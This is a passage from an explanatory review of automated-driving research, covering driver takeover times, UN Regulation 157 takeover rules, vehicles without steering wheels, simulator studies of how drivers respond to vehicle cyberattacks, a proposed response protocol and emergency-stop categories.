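Liang, Kästle and colleagues examined these stages separately in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025). They put 57 drivers in a simulator on a two-lane motorway with a 100 km/h limit. Each driver went through nine scenarios, combining three levels of traffic with three versions of a memory task. For the task, a blue box appeared in a series of positions, and the driver had to press a button when the position matched the current target or an earlier one. Between 30 and 60 seconds into each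 session, three beeps and a text message signalled the driver to take over. The car was then seven seconds from reaching a crash ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to avoid it.

After excluding faulty and incomplete trials, the researchers analysed 466 takeovers. They used questionnaires and eye tracking to estimate each driver's situation awareness and "spare capacity", which is how far the driver's ability exceeds the demands of the task. They tested how much each measure helped a statistical model predict what the driver did.

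Situation awareness was mainly useful for predicting drivers' first reactions. Adding it to basic facts about the driver cut the model's typical error by about 9% for the time to press the takeover button and about 10% for the time to look back at the road. How alert drivers felt before the request was the best single predictor of how fast they pressed the button. Spare capacity was more useful than situation awareness for predicting the time to the first conscious steering or pedal input, cutting the error by about 12% compared with 6%.

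Drivers who reported less spare capacity also steered more sharply and accelerated and braked harder. Neither measure significantly improved predictions of how close the car came to a collision, which depended more on the driver's age, experience and driving style. The results fit the idea that reacting quickly and manoeuvring well draw on partly different abilities. However, drivers rated their capacity after each takeover, so some may have rated it low because they had just had to swerve.

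### How long a takeover takes

The best-known average takeover time is 2.72 seconds. It comes from an analysis of 520 takeover cases in the research literature, which Liang and colleagues report in their review. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 m in that time. Individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

If a vehicle allows only enough time for the average driver to take over, many others will not have enough, because a minority of people take far longer than the rest. These slow responses matter most for safety, and an average does not show them. In one study of takeovers with no urgent hazard, which Wang and Zhou cite, people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control.

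Other tasks can slow people down, but the effect depends on the task. In one simulator experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic. A phone conversation raised the average only to 2.76 seconds. Heavy traffic without another task raised it to 3.52 seconds, presumably because drivers had to check more vehicles before choosing what to do. In another experiment, people watching a video responded slightly faster than people talking on the phone, whatever kind of warning they received. Both groups were slowest when the warning was only visual.

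The evidence on age is mixed. The traffic experiment found no significant difference between younger and older drivers. In another experiment, where people were reading in light traffic and had plenty of time, the older group averaged 4.33 seconds and the younger group 3.61.

Drivers respond faster when they have less time. In the 2013 experiment, they took 2.10 seconds to respond when the hazard was five seconds away and 2.89 seconds when it was seven seconds away. But a hurried response may be violent, and the researchers recommended at least seven seconds of warning. If the request comes very early, though, the driver may see nothing wrong and treat it as a false alarm.

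Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long a particular driver will need to take over in a given situation, then add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended allowances averaged roughly nine seconds, six more than drivers took to take over. They expect outcomes to improve as the allowance grows and then decline slowly once it becomes too long, but this is still a hypothesis. The proposal also depends on predicting the slow drivers correctly. If the car mistakes a slow driver for a fast one, an adaptive allowance could be worse than a generous fixed one.

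A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, De Winter and colleagues found that people also responded faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. This suggests that training can help, but it also makes laboratory response times look better than they should. In the nine-scenario study, people had a practice drive, knew that a request was coming, and never waited more than a minute for it, whereas a real driver might get the first request in a month after an hour of reading.

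### Why simulator figures may not transfer

The review also reports 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles from four manufacturers. The average takeover time was only 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the wider literature, and averages for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

This doesn't show that ordinary drivers would be quicker on real roads. Manufacturers' test vehicles usually carry safety drivers, who have less to catch up on than someone reading a book. Simulators also remove the danger, which could make people either slower or more reckless. The two sets of figures differ in too many ways to derive a conversion factor between them.

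Wang and Zhou studied takeovers during ordinary driving with Level 2 systems. Their dataset contains 16,446 recorded takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 models of car, most of them in North America. Many of the recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people can add to their own cars. The researchers removed takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, and analysed the remaining 6,206.

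The study can't be used to measure takeover time because there was usually no request to take over in these cases. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the system switched off, so both were briefly acting on the car. The median gap was 0.08 seconds, and it depended partly on how each car handled the driver's input.

The researchers measured time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the one in front if both kept their present speeds. A car that is 30 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of three seconds. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after the system switched off was below the lowest in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, average time to collision reached its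 minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

The data don't support the conclusion that human drivers made things worse. The study can't show what would have happened if the system had stayed on, and drivers probably took over because the situation was already deteriorating. Time to collision can also keep falling during an adequate response. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, time to collision rises only when the closing speed is shrinking at a rate greater than *c*²/*s*, which is 3.3 m/s² in the example above. A steady rate of half that, about 1.7 m/s², is enough to avoid contact.

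Recovery took a little longer. The researchers estimated that the car took a median of 2.1 seconds to stop closing on the one ahead or return to its earlier margin, and that about a quarter of cases had not recovered after five seconds. A collision-warning system that eased its warnings as soon as the driver touched the brake would do so too early.

### Sharing control during the handover

A car could let the driver and the computer share control for a while instead of switching directly from one to the other. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested an early version with 32 drivers in a simulator. The computer combined the driver's steering and pedal inputs with those of a model based on a recorded expert driver, giving each half the weight throughout rather than shifting control gradually to the driver.

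Participants followed another car on a misty urban road. The car ahead braked as hard as it could, either one second after the takeover request (the easier scenario) or at the same moment (the urgent scenario). Each person took over with and without shared control.

On average, shared control kept the cars further from a collision in both scenarios. In the urgent one, 26 drivers increased their lowest time to collision by more than 0.2 seconds, five did about the same and one did worse. Several drivers still crashed with shared control.

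The driver who did worse reacted 0.8 seconds faster than in the ordinary takeover but didn't slow the car effectively. His score on a standard workload questionnaire rose by almost 19 points. Among the five drivers whose safety hardly changed, workload rose by about six points on average. The average among the 26 who improved was almost unchanged, but individual scores varied so widely that workload must have risen noticeably for some of them. One driver is too few to establish that workload caused the poor result, though braking in an emergency is plausibly harder when the car responds to only half of the driver's input.

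The participants were between 22 and 34 years old and had an average of 3.4 years' driving experience, so the experiment can't show how older or more experienced drivers would cope. Regulation 157 permits steering support that fades after a takeover, but its ban on automatically switching to another continuous driving mode seems to rule out a fixed 50:50 arrangement.

### Takeover timing in UN Regulation 157

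Under the United Nations rules, when the car must prompt the driver to take over depends on whether it can foresee the problem. If it can, as with a motorway exit where the feature stops working, it must prompt the driver early enough that it could still stop beforehand without the driver's help. If the problem is unexpected, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, the car must prompt the driver as soon as it detects the problem. The same applies to a failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation.

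The sequence then runs as follows:

1. At the start of the request, the car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops.
2. Within four seconds, the warning becomes stronger. If the car is moving, it must now include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration or a brief tug of the brakes.
3. The car keeps driving throughout. It may slow down, but it should not normally stop yet.
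4. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a stopping manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the request began. After a severe failure it may begin immediately.

During the stop, the car switches on its hazard lights and normally aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over. Once the car has stopped, it can't move off again without manual input, and the feature stays unavailable until someone restarts the car.

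At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² then takes about nine seconds and another 163 m. A driver who never responds could travel more than half a kilometre after the takeover request if the car doesn't slow down sooner.

An obstacle in the road can leave the driver less than the ten seconds allowed for a takeover. At 130 km/h, the regulation requires sensors with a range of at least 150 m, a distance the car covers in just over four seconds. The average driver in the research might manage a first input by then, but many would not. The regulation therefore requires the car itself to brake or swerve in an emergency, even during a takeover request. The seven seconds in simulator experiments are the time until a crash, so they are not directly comparable with the regulation's ten seconds, after which the car starts to stop by itself.

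The car also has to check beforehand that somebody could respond. It must detect at least two signs of an available driver within the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement. If it can't, it gives a warning and begins a takeover request within 15 seconds. Unfastening the seat belt, or leaving the seat for more than a second, also triggers a request. These checks can detect a sleeping driver, but they can miss one who is absorbed in a novel, because that driver still blinks and moves their head.

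These times come from the version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four later supplements, adopted up to June 2025, on matters such as data recording, electrical interference and lane changes. None of them changes the takeover times. The Council of the EU then listed Regulation 157 among the many that the UN vehicle forum might amend in June 2026. At that meeting the forum adopted 92 amendments to fit existing regulations to vehicles with an ADS, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). That purpose gives no particular reason to expect new takeover times, but only the amended text could show whether they changed. GlobalAutoRegs also records a further British and German proposal in September on manufacturers' safety management.

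### Vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals

A person can take over manually only if the vehicle has manual controls. A Level 4 vehicle doesn't need a person as its fallback, so its makers can leave out the steering wheel and pedals. The June 2026 amendments are partly meant to accommodate such vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* explains that they keep the older regulations applicable to future designs without traditional controls.

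In the United States, many federal safety standards assume that a vehicle has a driver and ordinary controls. A manufacturer whose design doesn't meet these standards can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for a temporary exemption, traditionally for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The agency can also exempt vehicles for research and demonstrations. It granted an exemption of this kind in August 2025 to Zoox, an Amazon company whose robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals. An exemption excuses a vehicle from particular standards but doesn't certify that its automated driving system drives safely.

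One argument for removing the controls is that the passengers may be unfit to drive. A robotaxi may carry a child, a drunk adult or someone who has never learned to drive. Even a licensed driver who looks up from a phone would need several seconds to understand the scene, and might grab the wheel just as the car was correctly avoiding something. Without a wheel, nobody can accidentally disengage the automation by bumping it with a knee, or wrongly believe that they are driving. Manufacturers also can't rely on a passenger to compensate for weaknesses in the ADS.

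A steering wheel and brake pedal that work independently of the automated driving system let people intervene when that system fails. An alert passenger in a runaway vehicle may have plenty of time to act, since the problem continues from one street to the next. A stop button could serve much of the same purpose if it doesn't depend on the failed software. It would be simpler to use than a steering wheel and would not require a driving licence.

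Emergency crews may need to move a vehicle that has stopped in the wrong place, which a stop button can't do. Waymo's instructions for emergency services allow for someone to drive the car away manually, which works because the car has a steering wheel. If a vehicle without one is blocking a fire engine, the crew must drag it clear, connect a portable controller, or wait for remote staff to move it. On a railway crossing, they may not have time for any of these.

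## How drivers respond to cyberattacks

In most takeover experiments, the car alerts the driver to take over, and the driver has good reason to trust the alert. In a cyberattack, the driver has no such reliable alert. The car may behave oddly without explanation, or the screen may show a message that the attacker wrote, and the driver has to work out what is wrong while the car keeps moving.

A silent failure is a fault or attack that the vehicle doesn't announce. With an announced attack, the driver at least knows that something has happened, although the announcement may be misleading. Much of the evidence on how drivers respond comes from four experiments with a total of 139 drivers. Three experiments took place in simulators and one in a truck on a public road.

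### A ransom demand on the touchscreen

For *Under pressure* (2023), Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell recruited 38 people, one of whom withdrew with simulator sickness, to ride in a moving simulator built around a full-size Ford Focus. The simulated car's Level 3 feature could keep its lane, control its speed and overtake. The researchers told participants that they were ultimately responsible for driving if the system failed and could take over or hand back control whenever they liked. Each person took three 12-minute rides and worked on a paper word search while the car drove itself along a motorway.

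One ride had no failures. On another, the turn signals did not come on as the car overtook, and the driver got no alert. On the remaining ride, a ransomware message appeared on the touchscreen just as the car began to overtake. It showed the participant's name, which they had typed in earlier, and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect their encrypted personal data. A button marked "Pay after my trip" brought back the map. Neither failure affected how the car drove, and the car never issued a takeover request.

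Nine drivers took over after the ransomware appeared, six after the turn signals failed, and none on the uneventful ride. Payre and colleagues write in their abstract that drivers took over more often after the ransomware, but their own analysis found no significant difference. Even if all six were among the nine, only three people would have reacted to one failure and not the other, and all three would have reacted to the same failure by chance a quarter of the time. The difference was clearer in the word search, which 32 people resumed after the silent turn-signal failure, compared with 24 after the ransomware.

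Only one of the six drivers who took over after the silent failure reported noticing the missing signals. The other five may have been uneasy about the overtaking manoeuvre itself, so counting takeovers would apparently overstate how many drivers responded to the failure.

One driver took over and crashed 4.02 seconds after the ransomware appeared. The car was still driving properly, so taking over only added risk, and the best response was to leave the automation on and watch the road. The driver couldn't have known this, since an attacker who can write on the touchscreen might also be able to control the steering. The researchers who hacked the Jeep near St. Louis controlled both its radio and its accelerator. But a driver who looks at the road before grabbing the wheel can at least see whether the car is keeping its lane and what is beside it.

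Drivers who took over after the ransomware attack turned the steering wheel much more than the automated system did, which Payre and colleagues interpret as poorer control. The comparison is unfair to the drivers, because people normally steer less smoothly than a scripted simulation. Nobody took over on the uneventful ride, so there is no calm takeover to compare with. The drivers who took over also drove more slowly, at about 57 mph compared with 61, which might have been sensible caution.

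Leaving the automation on wasn't always a sign of good judgement either. Some drivers looked at the ransomware for more than 12 seconds, according to a summary of related work by Ban and Jeon, in *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks*. At 61 mph, the car would have travelled over 300 m in that time, and these drivers would have been slow to notice if it had begun to drift.

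### Drivers who noticed but didn't stop

Drivers who are watching the road should be better able to respond than drivers doing another task, such as a word search. *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks* (Aliebrahimi, 2022) tested 20 drivers aged 21 to 48 in a simulated Level 2 car that stayed in its lane and held a set speed of 55 mph. Participants knew they had to monitor the road and take over if necessary, but not that the experiment was about cyberattacks. Each took four drives of about four minutes, in random order, with a different attack in the last minute of each drive.

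In one attack, a bright light repeatedly filled the windscreen for five seconds at a time, blocking the driver's view and blinding the car's sensors. After about 30 seconds, the car would hit a road worker unless the driver stopped it. In another, stickers on a stop sign prevented the car from recognising it. The third made the instrument panel repeatedly go dark and come back on. The last made the traffic lights at a junction switch between red and green every two seconds while other cars were crossing.

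| Attack | Drivers who noticed, out of 20 | Drivers who stopped | Drivers who noticed but didn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 19 | 13 | 7 |
| Altered stop sign | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Flickering instrument panel | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Flickering traffic lights | 19 | 14 | 6 |

Over the 80 drives, participants stopped 37 times, braked without stopping eight times and changed lanes once. They did nothing in the other 34 cases. The attacks led to nine crashes. Drivers responded in 46% of cases if only full stops count, or 58% if any intervention does.

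Aliebrahimi measured noticing with a multiple-choice question after each drive. For the altered sign, drivers chose which unusual situation they had noticed from a list that included a physical change to the stop sign. Seeing the answer listed can help people recognise something they barely registered at the time, so the figures for noticing may be too high. This can't easily explain why seven people who remembered a light blocking their view still let the car drive on. Aliebrahimi suggests that they trusted the automation too much.

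Three drivers missed the stickers but stopped anyway because they saw that the car wasn't going to. They didn't need to know why it had failed to recognise the sign. The traffic-light attack produced the most stops, possibly because drivers know from experience that entering a junction can be dangerous when the lights are unreliable.

Aliebrahimi treated a complete stop as the safest response to all four attacks, reasoning that a compromised vehicle shouldn't continue. That reasoning is convincing for the bright light, although a driver who can't see also has to worry about traffic behind. Stopping was clearly right at the sign and the junction too, but for a different reason, since those attacks altered the surroundings. The car itself might have been fit to continue once the driver had dealt with the sign or the lights.

 

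Drivers had less reason to stop when the instrument panel flickered. The car kept its lane and speed, and they could still see the road. With less than a minute of the drive left, a driver who carried on while looking for a place to pull in was behaving reasonably, but the experiment would count that driver as having ignored the attack.

The thesis also links knowledge of cybersecurity to situation awareness. People who knew terms such as "spoofing" (faking a signal or identity) tended to score higher on questions about the driving scene. Seven of 28 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. With only 20 participants, though, the individual results are fragile. The comparisons used awareness scores, not stopping, so they don't show that a driver who understands spoofing is more likely to brake.

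### Ten minutes of training

Teaching drivers how to respond to an attack might help more than alerting them to it, if many notice the attack but don't know what to do. *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* (Parker, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches. Its 32 participants, aged 18 to 26, drove in a simulator, a stationary Ford Fusion surrounded by screens. They seem to have driven manually, since the paper describes no automated driving, although Ban and Jeon later classed the experiment as Level 3.

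Four groups of eight drivers took part. One received training, one received warnings in the car, one received both and one received neither. After an uneventful first drive, the two groups with training spent about ten minutes learning about the dangers of cyberattacks and how to respond. Everyone then experienced three attacks in the same order. First a siren sounded with no emergency vehicle nearby, then the airbag and check-engine lights flashed, and finally an experimenter took control of the car and made it weave between lanes.

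Trained drivers were much more likely to pull over. Their odds of pulling over (the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so) were about 6.6 times those of drivers who received neither training nor warnings. For drivers who received both, the odds were about 52 times as high. These estimates are very imprecise, with standard errors that imply a plausible range of about 2 to 24 for training alone and about 6 to over 400 for the combination. The uncertainty may be greater still because each person contributed three drives and the researchers don't mention adjusting for this.

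Part of the training also closely resembled the test. One training question was what drivers would do if their vehicle changed lanes by itself, as it did in the third attack. The result shows that people can apply a lesson they have just learned, but not that they would remember it a year later or apply it to a very different attack.

Drivers looked at the warnings when they appeared, but warnings alone didn't significantly increase pulling over. This isn't strong evidence against warnings in general, because only the warning for the lane changes told people to "slow down and prepare to pull over". For the siren and the dashboard lights, a voice said the driver's comfort and convenience might suffer and there might be some distraction, but it gave no advice.

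Timing may also have been a problem. The warnings came about five seconds after each attack began, but *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems* (Wang, Parker and colleagues, 2024) reports that each attack lasted only two to four seconds. If both figures are right, the first burst was over before the warning began.

Wang and colleagues' paper is a fuller analysis of the same 32 drivers, so it isn't a replication. It covers their speed, hard braking and cautious behaviour, such as checking mirrors. Training and warnings had moderate effects, and only in some attacks, which is a weaker result than one would expect from the figures for pulling over.

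Pulling over was a reasonable response to all three attacks, so one practised response worked without the driver having to identify the attack. A driver who hears a siren should make way for an emergency vehicle, even if there turns out not to be one. Flashing warning lights justify stopping when there is a convenient place. A driver whose car changes lanes by itself should leave the road quickly if the car still responds to the controls.

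A more recent experiment supports training in automated cars. *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks* (Petkac, 2026) randomly assigned participants to a training method called 3M or to a placebo programme, then exposed them to three types of attack in a simulator. The trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the vehicle more steadily. Giving the other group a placebo programme made the comparison better than one with no programme at all. Both improvements are useful, but they don't establish that drivers chose the right moment to take over.

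### Three instructions in a real truck

Lanigan (2025), in *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack*, found the strongest effect with an even simpler intervention. In the study, 50 people aged 19 to 69 drove a truck in Colorado. The truck's maximum loaded weight was 26,000 lb, about the heaviest an American can drive on an ordinary licence. Nineteen participants were professionals, including firefighters and commercial drivers. Everyone drove manually, and those new to large vehicles practised first.

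About halfway along a 20-mile route, a researcher in the passenger seat triggered the attack from a laptop. The speedometer and engine-speed needles dropped to zero, all the dashboard warning lights came on, and a tone beeped twice a second. The steering, brakes and engine still worked. The road was quiet, with a 40 mph limit and a shoulder where the driver could stop at any time. The attack lasted 60 seconds unless the driver stopped sooner.

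Lanigan told participants that the study was about identifying drivers by their driving styles. The control group heard nothing about cyberattacks. Lanigan warned the "aware" group that an attack was possible and told them to respond as they normally would. The third group received the same warning and, on paper and in a slideshow, a three-step protocol: check surroundings, slow down, pull over.

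| | Control | Aware | Aware with protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drivers who stopped | 1 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Professional drivers who stopped | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Average distance, ordinary drivers | 828 m | 674 m | 224 m |
| Average distance, professional drivers | 520 m | 312 m | 254 m |
| Average reaction time, all drivers | 30.29 s | 16.12 s | 7.53 s |

Most of the ordinary drivers in the first two groups didn't stop, although the abstract of the journal article on the experiment, *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, calls these distances "stopping distances". The figures for those groups are mostly the distance a truck travels in a minute, which is 1,073 m at 40 mph. The distances for the protocol group do describe actual stops. At 40 mph, the truck would cover about 135 m in 7.53 seconds, which leaves roughly 90 to 120 m for slowing down,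 enough for a gentle stop rather than a panicked one.

Lanigan measured reaction time as the time until the driver's foot completely left the accelerator, and recorded 60 seconds for anyone who never lifted it. A few such drivers can raise a group's average a great deal, so the average of 30.29 seconds isn't how long a typical driver took to react. Reaction times differed by a statistically significant amount between the control and protocol groups, but the aware group didn't differ significantly from either. Awareness alone didn't significantly increase stopping, but it did make drivers ease off the accelerator for more of the attack.

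Pulling over was the right response here. The drivers had no working speedometer, a red "stop" light was on, and nobody could tell whether the brakes would fail next. The road was quiet and had somewhere to stop. Even so, some who kept going may have had understandable reasons. They were driving a borrowed truck beside a researcher who didn't seem alarmed, and 60 seconds isn't long to decide that a fault is serious.

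Every driver in the protocol group stopped, partly because Lanigan had told them how to respond, whereas the aware group was asked to behave normally. The experiment shows that people can remember three short steps during a drive and carry them out under mild stress. Ordinary drivers given the steps stopped as reliably as professionals. The experiment can't show how many would follow a leaflet they received when they bought the vehicle.

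### Noticing, diagnosing and acting

Whether drivers notice an attack does not determine whether they act. When the instrument panel flickered, all but one noticed but did not act, while three who missed the stickers still stopped at the sign. Diagnosis, or working out what caused the problem and what it affects, is a separate step, and measures of speed show very little about it.

Ban and Jeon put 45 drivers in a simulated Level 4 car travelling at 55 mph and announced six attacks with a beep and a message on the central screen. Drivers responded by pressing a pedal, which took an average of 3.79 seconds for those with nothing else to do, 4.57 seconds for those typing on a laptop and 4.62 seconds for those typing while playing a word game. The side tasks delayed the response by about 0.8 seconds, in which the car travelled about 20 m.

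But the pedal press could mean braking, confirming a takeover or simply acknowledging the message, so a fast press wasn't necessarily a correct response. Each message had about 25 words, which would take six seconds to read at an ordinary speed of around four words a second, so many people probably pressed the pedal before they finished reading. Response times didn't differ significantly between attacks that seemed to concern safety and those that didn't, such as one that displayed the wrong driver's name.

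In one of the safety-related attacks, a hacker falsified the speed reading, and the car told the driver to slow down. A driver who braked promptly was acting on false information. Braking slightly on an empty road would do little harm, but the example shows why a quick reaction can't be the only measure of success.

Drivers may rarely need a full diagnosis, and often couldn't make one from the driver's seat. Wang and colleagues note that real attacks on vehicles are relatively rare, so most strange dashboard behaviour presumably has an ordinary cause. Lanigan points out that drivers who expect an attack may mistake a routine maintenance light for a sign of one. It matters more whether the car is still driving safely, which a driver can check by looking at the road, and whether it responds to the controls, which they can check by slowing down gently.

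### How far the results apply

The truck drivers were already steering and watching the road, so they only had to decide to stop, but a Level 3 user who has been reading must first understand the traffic. In Ban and Jeon's experiment, drivers with no side task scored 84 out of 100 on questions about the road and what might happen next, while the two groups with side tasks scored about 29 and 30. The same three-step protocol would probably take longer in an automated car, and its first step would matter more.

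Automation also gives the driver the option of leaving the system on, as the ransomware case required, whereas the driver of a manually driven truck has to keep steering. A protocol that required every driver to take over immediately would have made that case worse.

In both settings, people seemed reluctant to stop for a problem confined to the dashboard. None of the 20 drivers in the Level 2 car stopped when the instrument panel flickered, and only one of 11 unprepared ordinary drivers stopped the truck. But in an earlier simulator study that Aliebrahimi cites, half of the ten participants pulled over when a check-engine light came on.

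With samples this small, one stop among 11 drivers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 41%, so Lanigan's suggestion that nine out of ten drivers would continue is too precise. Even 17 stops among 17 drivers are compatible with a true rate as low as about 80%. The two ranges are still far apart, which makes it hard to attribute the effect of the protocol to chance alone.

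A bigger problem is that participants had reason to expect something unusual. Aliebrahimi's participants experienced an attack on every drive, so by the second or third they probably expected something odd. Parker's trained drivers had just learned about cyberattacks. Lanigan's control group comes closest to ordinary drivers facing an attack unprepared, but even they knew they were in a study. People miss more hazards when hazards are rare, so a driver who has had years of normal trips is likely to respond less well than most of these participants.

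The experiments also provide little evidence about people who can't drive the vehicle or whose own vehicle isn't the target. Alam, Bryans and colleagues, in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, put 50 people through simulated robotaxi rides to study how attacks affect passengers' trust and sense of safety. Georgia Tech researchers are studying drivers who encounter a hacked car on the road. A reporter who tried the simulator kept a distance behind the erratic car for a while, then accelerated past it, according to The National's *Driverless vehicles are now in hackers' crosshairs* (2025). Passing left the reporter in front of a car that could still behave unpredictably.

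### What a response protocol should contain

Lanigan's three steps are a good starting point because they are short and don't depend on knowing the cause. For a car with automated driving, they need an additional step about whether to take over. The experiments suggest something like this:

1. Look at the road before you look at the screen.
2. If the car is driving dangerously, brake and steer. If it is driving normally, leave the automation on and be ready to take over.
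3. Slow down and stop at the next safe place.
4. Once you have stopped, switch the car off and call for help.

The first step addresses both the long looks at the ransomware and the hurried takeover that ended in a crash. The second relies on what the driver can see the car doing. Examples of dangerous driving would help, such as leaving the lane, failing to slow for a red light or continuing when the windscreen is obscured. A takeover request should override the advice to leave the automation on, because ignoring a real request could leave nobody in control. If the request is false, a driver who has looked at the road ends up driving a working car.

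The third step is to stop at "the next safe place" because few roads are as convenient for stopping as Lanigan's. Stopping immediately in a motorway lane could be more dangerous than driving another mile with a dark instrument panel. Requiring drivers to stop at once for any strange message would also let an attacker block a road just by changing what appears on their screens. The third step only works if someone can control the car. If it no longer responds to the brakes or steering, the driver needs another way to stop it.

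Wang and colleagues also list using the hazard lights and shutting down network services as ideal responses. The hazard lights fit into the third step because the driver can switch them on with one button. If disconnecting the network means searching through a menu, the driver should wait until the car has stopped.

Drivers should learn the protocol for responding to a cyberattack before one happens. Thirteen of Ban and Jeon's participants wanted spoken alerts that explained the attack and suggested what to do, and such alerts could help when the warning system is intact. But an attacker who controls the screen and speakers could supply false instructions, so drivers also need a copy of the protocol outside the car's systems. A printed card would be harder to tamper with, and occasional practice would make drivers less dependent on reading it while driving.

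This four-step version is untested. A fair trial would use an automated car, leave several months between the training and the attack, and include harmless faults as well as attacks. It should also include cases where taking over is the wrong response, because if the trial counted only how many people stopped, drivers who stopped every time would score well.

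## Emergency stops and minimal risk conditions

An emergency stop is a command that ends a vehicle's motion and has priority over its other tasks. A driver needs one if the brake pedal fails, and a robotaxi passenger needs one because they have no pedal to press. Factories used emergency stops long before cars did. Most of the rules for factory stops also apply to cars, but the simplest method, cutting the power, doesn't suit a moving car.

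### How machines stop

The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop:

- In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power at once and the machine comes to rest however it can.
- In a category 1 stop, the machine uses its power to brake in a controlled way and loses it once it is stationary.
- In a category 2 stop, the machine also brakes in a controlled way but keeps its power, so it can move off again.

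Only categories 0 and 1 qualify as emergency stops. A companion standard, ISO 13850, requires the emergency stop to work at all times and in every operating mode, and to override the machine's other functions. One person must be able to trigger it with a single action. The machine must then stay stopped until someone resets the button by hand. The reset must not restart the machine, only allow a separate start command.

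Cutting power immediately (Category 0) suits a bench saw because the saw stays in place while the blade runs down. A car that lost drive power at 65 mph, with nothing applying the brakes, might roll for about 1.4 km, assuming air resistance and friction slowed it by 0.3 m/s² on average. If the power cut also disabled the steering motor, the computer and the lights, nothing would steer the car over that distance, and drivers behind would get no warning. Some factory machines have a similar problem, such as a crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet and drops its load when it loses power.

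An emergency stop for a car has to resemble a category 1 stop, because the brakes, steering, hazard lights and enough of the sensors need power until the car is stationary. The drive motor can then lose power, while the lights, door releases and telephone link stay on.

The rule that the stop must always be available means that a passenger's stop button, like an electronic brake pedal, needs a path to the brakes that bypasses the ADS computer. Robotaxis differ most from factory practice on the reset rule, because many of them can start moving again without anyone's permission.

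### Stopping distances and stopping places

A car needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to brake to a stop, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. At 65 mph (29.1 m/s), braking at 8 m/s², which is about as hard as most cars can brake on a dry road, takes 53 m and just under four seconds. Braking at 3 m/s², which is firm but not alarming, takes 141 m and almost ten seconds. Each second of delay before the brakes take hold adds 29 m.

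The shorter stop can be more dangerous for the people behind. Consider a car following two seconds, or 58 m, behind another. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 114 m to stop. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the following car has only 111 m and hits it at about 14 mph. If the front car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap need not shrink by more than about 7 m. Hard braking therefore makes sense when there is something ahead to avoid, but it is a poor response to a software fault when the road ahead is clear.

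The place where the car stops matters as much as how hard it brakes.

| Manoeuvre | What must still work | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking in lane | Brakes | There is a person or obstacle close ahead | Traffic behind |
| Controlled stop in lane | Brakes, steering, enough sensing to follow the lane | The car can't tell whether the next lane is clear | Standing in live traffic |
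| Pulling onto the shoulder | The same, plus a view to the side and rear | There is a shoulder, and the fault leaves the car able to change lanes | A collision on the way across |
| Driving on to a safe place | Nearly everything | The problem doesn't affect the driving | The fault gets worse on the way |

At 65 mph, a car takes 55 seconds to reach an exit a mile away. That is a long time to drive with failing brakes, but a lost telephone signal does no harm in that time if the car can drive without it.

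Stops that don't require a lane change are easier to specify. ISO (2024) published a standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, which bring an automated vehicle to a safe stop, and its first part covers stopping straight ahead and stopping in lane. A badly damaged car can still perform these stops, but they leave it in the way of other traffic.

### Who can order a stop

A driver stops the vehicle with the brake pedal and controls how hard it brakes. Almost everyone else has to request a stop that the ADS carries out, and buttons that look alike can send quite different requests.

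Waymo's robotaxis have a "pull over" button on the passenger screen and in the app. It requests an end to the trip, and the car then looks for a suitable place nearby, which may be round the next corner, rather than stopping immediately as a machine does when someone presses a factory emergency stop. When Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, the employee in the front passenger seat had separate on-screen buttons for pulling over and for stopping in the lane. In Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, an SOS button connects the passenger to staff, as a passenger's account reported by AP (2026) shows. A frightened passenger could easily think that such a button stops the car.

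In European Union law, the on-board operator can request a stop. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) also lets a "remote intervention operator" outside the vehicle request a minimal risk manoeuvre if it is safe. Some fully automated vehicles also have a driver's seat and a manual mode, but they may change modes only at a standstill. Someone in that seat who distrusts the car at 50 km/h has to get it to stop before taking the wheel, unlike a Level 3 user, who can take over while the car is moving.

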